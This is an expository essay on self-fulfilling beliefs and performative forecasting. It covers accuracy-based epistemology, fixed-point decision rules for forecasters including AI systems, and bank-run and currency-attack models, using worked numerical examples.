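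Their view also means that a rational person will sometimes know that other credences would have made her more accurate. They defend this by analogy with choosing a birthday present. You want to give your partner something she wants, so you buy her socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. The present matches her wishes perfectly, but this is a bad way to choose presents. They think accuracy should likewise come from fitting credences to the world. That seems right about Emily. But it makes the accuracy view more modest than originally promised, because the wish to be accurate doesn't by itself explain why changing the world to fit one's credences shouldn't count.

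In some cases no credence passes the test. Suppose Alice's boss is certain to promote her if her credence that she'll be promoted is below 50%, and certain not to otherwise. Like the school's rule for assigning tutors, this map jumps over the diagonal, so whatever credence she has, she should judge another to be more accurate. Konek and Levinstein conclude that Alice is irrational whatever she believes. They compare her to someone offered two buttons whose payouts depend on which one she prefers. If she prefers either button, that button pays $50 and the other pays $100. If she has no preference, one pays $10 and the other nothing, so she ought to have a preference. They attribute such cases to the world rather than to a flaw in their account of rationality. Anyone who thinks it must always be possible to be rational must reject their view.

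### When the most accurate credences are incoherent

Michael Caie argued in 2013 that it can be rational to have incoherent credences when those credences affect the facts. His examples were mostly sentences about a person's own credence in them, such as "My credence in this sentence is no more than 50%". Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, gives an example without self-reference. In it, your yoga teacher, who is never wrong, tells you that you will manage a handstand if and only if your credence that you will is at most 50%.

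Suppose your credences are coherent, so your credence in success and your credence in failure add up to 100%. The best you can do is 50% for each. You then succeed, and your losses add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. If you instead have 50% credence in success and 0% in failure, you still succeed, but your total loss is only 0.25. The most accurate credences available to you therefore add up to 50%. Caie concluded that if rationality requires us to get as close to the truth as we can, it sometimes requires us to be incoherent.

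This seems to contradict Joyce's proof. Here too some other set of credences is closer to the truth in every possible case, for example 75% in success and 25% in failure:

| Credence in success | Credence in failure | Total loss if you succeed | Total loss if you fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.125 | 1.125 |

The second row is better in both columns. But if you adopted those credences, you would fail, because 75% is above the limit, and your loss would be 1.125. The 0.125 measures how close those credences are to the truth when you don't hold them.

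### Two meanings of expected accuracy

Carr thinks that defenders of the accuracy view have confused two quantities. The first is how accurate you would be if you had certain credences. The second is how close those credences, considered only as numbers, are to the truth across all possibilities, including those in which you don't have them. Joyce's proof and later proofs about how people should revise their credences use the second quantity. But the usual reason for caring about these proofs is that a rational person tries to be accurate, which concerns the first.

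The difference is clearest in another of her handstand cases, which has the same response map as Leap. Your chance of success will equal your credence, which is currently 50%. On the second reading, being certain that you will succeed has an expected loss of 0.5, because there is a 50% chance that you fail, in which case the loss is 1. Staying at 50% looks better, because its expected loss is only 0.25. But you know that if you were certain of success, you would succeed and your loss would be zero. If you know what a quantity will be, your expectation of it should be that number. Carr concludes that the 0.5 is a fact about a mathematical function and can't be the expected loss of *your being* certain.

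She thinks using the first reading instead causes worse problems. Caie's case shows that it conflicts with coherence. It also conflicts with *conditionalization*, a standard rule for revising credences. Under this rule, when you learn something, your new credence in a claim should be the credence you already had in it on the supposition that what you learned is true. Suppose you thought before the class that you would be 50% likely to do the handstand if your chance of doing it equalled your credence that you would. When the teacher tells you that your chance does equal your credence, conditionalization requires a credence of 50%, but the first reading requires 0% or 100%.

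Carr argues that the evidence doesn't require such an extreme belief. The teacher's information favours neither success nor failure. You might also know from experience, or from a neuroscientist who has studied your brain, that you tend to remain unsure in situations like this, which is good evidence that your chance of success will be somewhere in the middle. It would also be strange if the same evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between.

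Her example also raises a difficulty for the distinction between acts and states. Joyce used a similar distinction in 2013 to answer Caie, suggesting that it may be wise to adopt the incoherent credences even though they are bad credences to have. This works when the resulting state has a fault of its own. But certainty that you will do the handstand is coherent and will turn out to be correct. If anything is wrong, it is the change from 50% to 100%, which you made without learning anything that supported it, so one can't praise the act and criticise only the state. Konek and Levinstein's test doesn't identify a fault in the change either, since every credence in Leap passes it.

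Carr keeps coherence and conditionalization and gives up the idea that rational belief aims at accuracy. She would have Emily believe what she sees and would let you stay at 50% about the handstand. But she can no longer explain these verdicts by saying that they make anyone's beliefs more accurate, and she admits that the second reading needs another justification.

The second reading also has odd consequences. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that you will be 70% confident tomorrow that you can do the handstand. Compare two ways of having that 70% confidence tomorrow: being certain that you have it, and being only 50% sure that you do. Being certain would make you more accurate about your own mind. But on the second reading, being certain has an expected loss of 0.5 and being 50% sure has an expected loss of only 0.25, because the calculation includes possibilities in which you aren't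 70% confident.

The first reading gets this comparison right, but it is too strict. It requires everyone to be completely certain what their own credences are, since that certainty would always be accurate. Carr objects that introspection is fallible, and that a psychologist could give someone good evidence that she is mistaken about how confident she is.

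## What could select one of several self-consistent beliefs?

The newspaper would be right whether it printed a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run, so requiring it to be honest doesn't determine whether about 10, 60 or 90 banks in 100 suffer runs.

### The most accurate forecast

The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected Brier loss of 0.09, compared with 0.24 for 60%. A newspaper that cares only about its score therefore has a reason to avoid 60%, but none to prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance.

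Oesterheld and colleagues prove that 60% can't be the best of the three under any strictly proper scoring rule. 60% is a weighted average of the other two forecasts, with a weight of 3/8 on 10% and 5/8 on 90%. Under these rules, the expected loss from honest forecasts follows a curve that bends downwards, so the loss at 60% is higher than the same weighted average of the losses at 10% and 90%. At least one of those two losses must therefore be lower.

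The argument also works with more than two outcomes. Suppose an election with three candidates has four self-consistent forecasts. Three each give a different candidate 80% and her two rivals 10% each, and the fourth gives every candidate a third. The even forecast is the average of the other three, so it can never have the best expected score. Yet someone who thinks forecasters shouldn't tip elections might want the even forecast.

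The tie between 10% and 90% depends on the numbers in this example. If the bank were slightly weaker, so that its lowest self-consistent forecast was 15%, the losses would be 0.1275 at 15% and 0.09 at 90%, and the newspaper would get a better score by printing 90%. A lopsided scoring rule, like the exponential one, can also break the tie in either direction, in which case whoever picks the rule is deciding how many banks suffer runs, probably without knowing it.

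### The starting point

A newspaper that keeps correcting its figure never compares the three forecasts. Whether it ends up near 10% or near 90% depends only on which side of 60% it starts. Oesterheld and colleagues see an advantage in this for AI systems, because a system trained this way doesn't choose its forecast to serve any goal. But that means it doesn't choose its forecast to protect depositors either, and the starting figure might just be left over from last year's panic. If every starting figure from 0 to 100% were equally likely, about 40% of newspapers would end up with a forecast near 90%.

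Someone with enough authority could use this to end a panic. Suppose the newspaper's forecast of a run has settled at 90%, and the central bank persuades everyone that the chance is 50%. The actual chance becomes 47.6%, and if the newspaper keeps correcting its forecast from there, the forecast falls below 12% after ten corrections. An announcement of 65% would fail, because the actual chance would then be 66% and the corrections would bring the forecast back up to 90%. So the central bank has to know roughly where the tipping point is, and depositors have to believe a sudden change of forecast.

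### The belief that would be best if true

Most people would print 10% because fewer families would be hurt. Although that is a natural reason to print a figure, it looks like a bad reason to believe it. Antill defends this kind of reason for self-fulfilling beliefs. He thinks we should believe whatever would be best if true. When the eccentric billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who believes she will be a millionaire, Antill's view is that a person should believe it because of the good the money would do.

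This sounds like wishful thinking, as when a fan believes that her team will win because she wants it to. Antill replies that the fan's wish affects her belief only while she doesn't notice its influence. She couldn't openly offer it as a reason to think that her team will win. The person at the billionaire's mercy can reason openly, "Whether I become rich depends on what I conclude, and I could help my family if I were rich, so I will be rich." Antill regards this as a decision about what is going to happen, and deciding is a reliable way to reach true beliefs about things one controls. He compares it to ordering soup at a restaurant. The diner knows that she will have soup, although someone else will cook it, and she doesn't have to predict this from her past habits.

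The weak point is the claim that people control whatever their self-fulfilling beliefs bring about, for which Antill concedes he has no decisive argument. A hiccup can have effects too, but nobody controls them just by hiccuping. He suggests that the believer is more like someone whose fairy godparent has promised to grant her wishes. The comparison seems fair for people who can settle what they believe by weighing what would be good. But Merton's anxious student may know that confidence would help him pass and still be unable to feel confident, so he can't decide the result this way.

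Antill also claims that failing to believe what would be best is an *epistemic* failing, which is harder to accept. Someone who concludes that she won't be a millionaire is right, so she seems to have chosen badly rather than misjudged the facts.

His rule applies only to beliefs that guarantee their own truth. Extending it to the bank takes some care, because the best possibility is no chance of a run, and a forecast of 0% would not make itself true. If the newspaper prints 0%, the chance is 8.1%.

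### FixDT

In 2023 Abram Demski, who wrote the story about Predict-O-Matic, described a decision theory for such cases called FixDT, short for fixed-point decision theory. He credited much of it to Scott Garrabrant and other colleagues. An agent starts with a view of how the world would respond to each set of credences it might have, in effect a response map. It considers only the self-consistent credences and adopts whichever has the highest expected value. If each run counts as a loss of 1, the self-consistent credences of 10%, 60% and 90% have expected losses of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so the agent adopts 10%. It can't adopt 0%, however good the results would be, because 0% isn't self-consistent.

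Demski hoped the same rule could cover ordinary actions. Suppose a robot's motor turns on whenever the robot is confident enough that it will. The robot can then move its arm by adopting the belief that the arm will move, much as people do on Velleman's account of intention. It doesn't need a separate list of available actions, provided it can learn which events depend on its beliefs.

But Demski doubts that it can always learn this. Suppose the newspaper wrongly thinks that the chance of a run is 0.45 + 0.5p when it prints p. The only self-consistent forecast is then 90%, so the newspaper prints 90%, and about ninety banks in a hundred suffer runs. The true map also gives a 90% chance of a run when the newspaper prints 90%, so the newspaper will never find its error by checking its records. It could discover that 10% is also self-consistent by printing lower figures in a few towns, but it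 believes those figures would be wrong, and under FixDT it can't adopt forecasts it believes are wrong.

Demski thinks that an agent has a better chance of learning self-consistent credences like 10% and 90%, where small errors shrink. If its forecasts are close to one of these credences, the outcomes are even closer, which favours theories that move the forecasts in the right direction. Near 60%, the outcomes push the forecasts further from 60%. Missing that credence loses nothing of value in the bank's case, but in other cases the fragile credence could be the best one.

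### Putting the goal into the objective

Machine-learning researchers usually give a system one loss to minimize, so anyone who wants fewer runs could include that goal in the loss. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) contrasts losses for forecasting with losses for steering. The Brier loss rewards accurate forecasts, whether or not the outcome is good. If people want the outcome y = 1, they can use the loss 1 − y, which is lower when that outcome occurs and doesn't depend on the forecast's accuracy.

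The newspaper's owner could combine the two kinds by adding half a point to the Brier loss for every run. The expected loss from an honest forecast is then p(1 − p) + 0.5p:

| Printed chance of a run | Brier loss | Added loss for runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

Of the three, 10% is now clearly the best. But the system could lower its total to about 0.12 by printing 2.5%, which would make the chance of a run 8.2%. An owner who also wants honesty must require it separately, as FixDT does.

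People may also disagree about the goal, or change their minds after training. Kim and Perdomo therefore propose learning how outcomes respond to decisions, and choosing the goal later. In the tutoring example, the model would predict that 90% of these pupils fail without a tutor and 10% with one. A head teacher who counts only failures would give them all tutors. If she also counted each tutor as 0.85 of a failure, the total per pupil would be 0.95 with a tutor (0.10 + 0.85) and 0.90 without, so she would give them none. She could try both goals without retraining the model.

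Real response maps may be far too complicated to learn exactly, but Kim and Perdomo prove that a simpler model can be enough for making good decisions. Given a collection of goals and a collection of decision rules, there is a single model, which they call a *performative omnipredictor*, that leads to decisions nearly as good as those of the best rule for each goal, even if the goals contradict one another. How complex the model has to be depends on the goals, the rules and the number of possible decisions, but not on how complicated the world is.

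To learn such a model, Kim and Perdomo need data in which decisions were assigned at random. A school might agree to assign tutors by lottery for a year. Newspapers would have to print randomly chosen forecasts in different towns. If they printed each of the three self-consistent forecasts in 33 towns, about 53 of the 99 banks would suffer runs, compared with about 10 if every newspaper printed 10%. The framework also assumes that a forecast affects only the case it is about, but a run in one town can frighten depositors in the next.

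### When no one person can choose

An editor can choose among forecasts because thousands of people will read the one she prints, but a depositor has no such influence. If she decides to believe that the bank is safe and leaves her money there while everyone else withdraws theirs, she loses it.

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained in 1983 how this can happen to a bank that has made good loans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred people each deposit $100. The bank lends the money for two years and earns 50%, but if it calls in a loan after one year, it gets back only what it lent. The bank promises $110 to anyone who withdraws after one year and divides whatever is left after two years among those who wait.

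Twenty depositors turn out to need their money after a year. If only they withdraw, they take $2,200. The remaining $7,800 grows to $11,700, so each of the other eighty gets about $146, which is better than taking $110 early. But if everyone tries to withdraw, the bank runs out of money after paying ninety people in full, and anyone who waits gets nothing. So whether you expect the others to wait or run, it is reasonable to do the same. The tipping point is about 73 withdrawals, which plays the same role as the 60% forecast.

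In Diamond and Dybvig's model, anything that everybody notices can shift these expectations, including a gloomy government forecast. Their remedy was deposit insurance. If the government guarantees at least $110 to people who wait, nobody gains by joining a run, so only the twenty who need their money withdraw and the guarantee costs nothing. Expecting a run is then no longer a self-consistent belief, so nobody has to select the good one. But insured depositors have less reason to care whether their bank lends recklessly.

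Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in 1998 that small differences in what people know can also leave only one outcome. They studied speculators attacking a currency. In the simplest game of this kind, the government's defence of its exchange rate fails if at least a share θ of speculators attack. Attacking costs c, which is between 0 and 1, and pays 1 if the defence fails. If every speculator knows θ exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, two expectations are self-consistent. If all the speculators expect an attack, they all attack and each gains 1 − c. If they all expect calm, nobody attacks, because a lone attacker would lose c.

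Now suppose that each speculator has only a private estimate of θ, with an error that is equally likely to be anything from −s to s. Before seeing their estimates, they think all values of θ over a wide range equally likely, including values below 0, where the defence fails without any attack, and above 1, where it survives every attack. Suppose speculators attack if their estimate is below some cut-off x*. The weaker the currency, the more estimates fall below the cut-off, so there is a critical strength θ* at which just enough of them attack:

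(x* − θ* + s)/(2s) = θ*.

The left-hand side is the share of estimates below x* when the true strength is θ*. A speculator whose estimate is exactly x* thinks that the true strength is equally likely to be anywhere within s of it. For her, the chance that the currency is weaker than θ*, so that the attack succeeds, is

(θ* − x* + s)/(2s).

The two fractions add up to 1, so her chance of success is 1 − θ*. At the cut-off, she must be indifferent between attacking and staying out, which means that her chance of success equals the cost c. Therefore

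θ* = 1 − c.

If attacking costs 0.3, a currency collapses when an attack by fewer than 70% of speculators would break it, and survives when it takes more. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the errors, s, so even tiny errors have this effect. They undermine the expectation that others won't attack. Speculators whose estimates are far enough below zero attack whatever they think the others will do. Those with slightly higher estimates know that many others have probably seen lower ones, so they attack too. The same reasoning applies to successively higher estimates until attacking is no longer worth the cost. Similar reasoning extends downwards from the strongest currencies.

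The strength of the currency and the cost of attacking it determine the outcome, without anyone having to choose it. The outcome can still be bad. If it takes 60% of speculators to break a currency, it collapses when the cost of attacking, c, is 0.3, although it would have survived if they had all stayed out. A government can save it by raising c above 0.4.

The single outcome also depends on speculators relying mostly on their private estimates. Later work on these games found that several outcomes can become self-consistent again if speculators all see the same precise public figure, because each then has a good idea of what the others think. A newspaper that publishes a trusted forecast may therefore help create a situation in which any of several forecasts could be correct.

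### Reporting the whole map

A forecaster who doesn't want to choose can report the whole response map, as the Scientist AI system could, and leave the choice to the editor or a bank regulator, who can be held responsible for it. Unlike relying on an accuracy score or an accidental starting point, this makes it clear that someone is choosing how many banks suffer runs.

Reporting the map also requires much more knowledge than making a single correct forecast. Perdomo's method for calibration works without the map, but a forecaster who reports the map has to know it even for figures that nobody has printed. She also has to know it precisely. Announcing 50% leads to a chance only 2.4 points lower, and that small gap is the only sign that repeated corrections would lead down towards 10%. To distinguish the gap from random variation with 95% confidence, she would need results from about 1,700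 similar towns whose newspapers had all printed 50%. Without such data, she has to rely on a theory of how depositors behave, and an error in the theory could make her miss a self-consistent forecast or report one that doesn't exist.

The map is useful to someone who can choose one figure and get depositors to believe it. If the newspaper printed the map instead, depositors would learn that both calm and panic were possible, but no single depositor could determine which would happen.

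But depositors may react differently once they know that an editor picked the figure for its effects. Demski imagines a news network whose honest forecasts keep drifting upwards because there are always about 5% more bank runs than it predicts. Its executives tell reporters to cut every forecast by 10%, and viewers can respond by adding the 10% back. Readers have less reason to correct an editor who prints only self-consistent figures. They may know that she chose 10% to keep the banks open, but if they check her record, they will find that about one bank in ten suffered a run, as she predicted.
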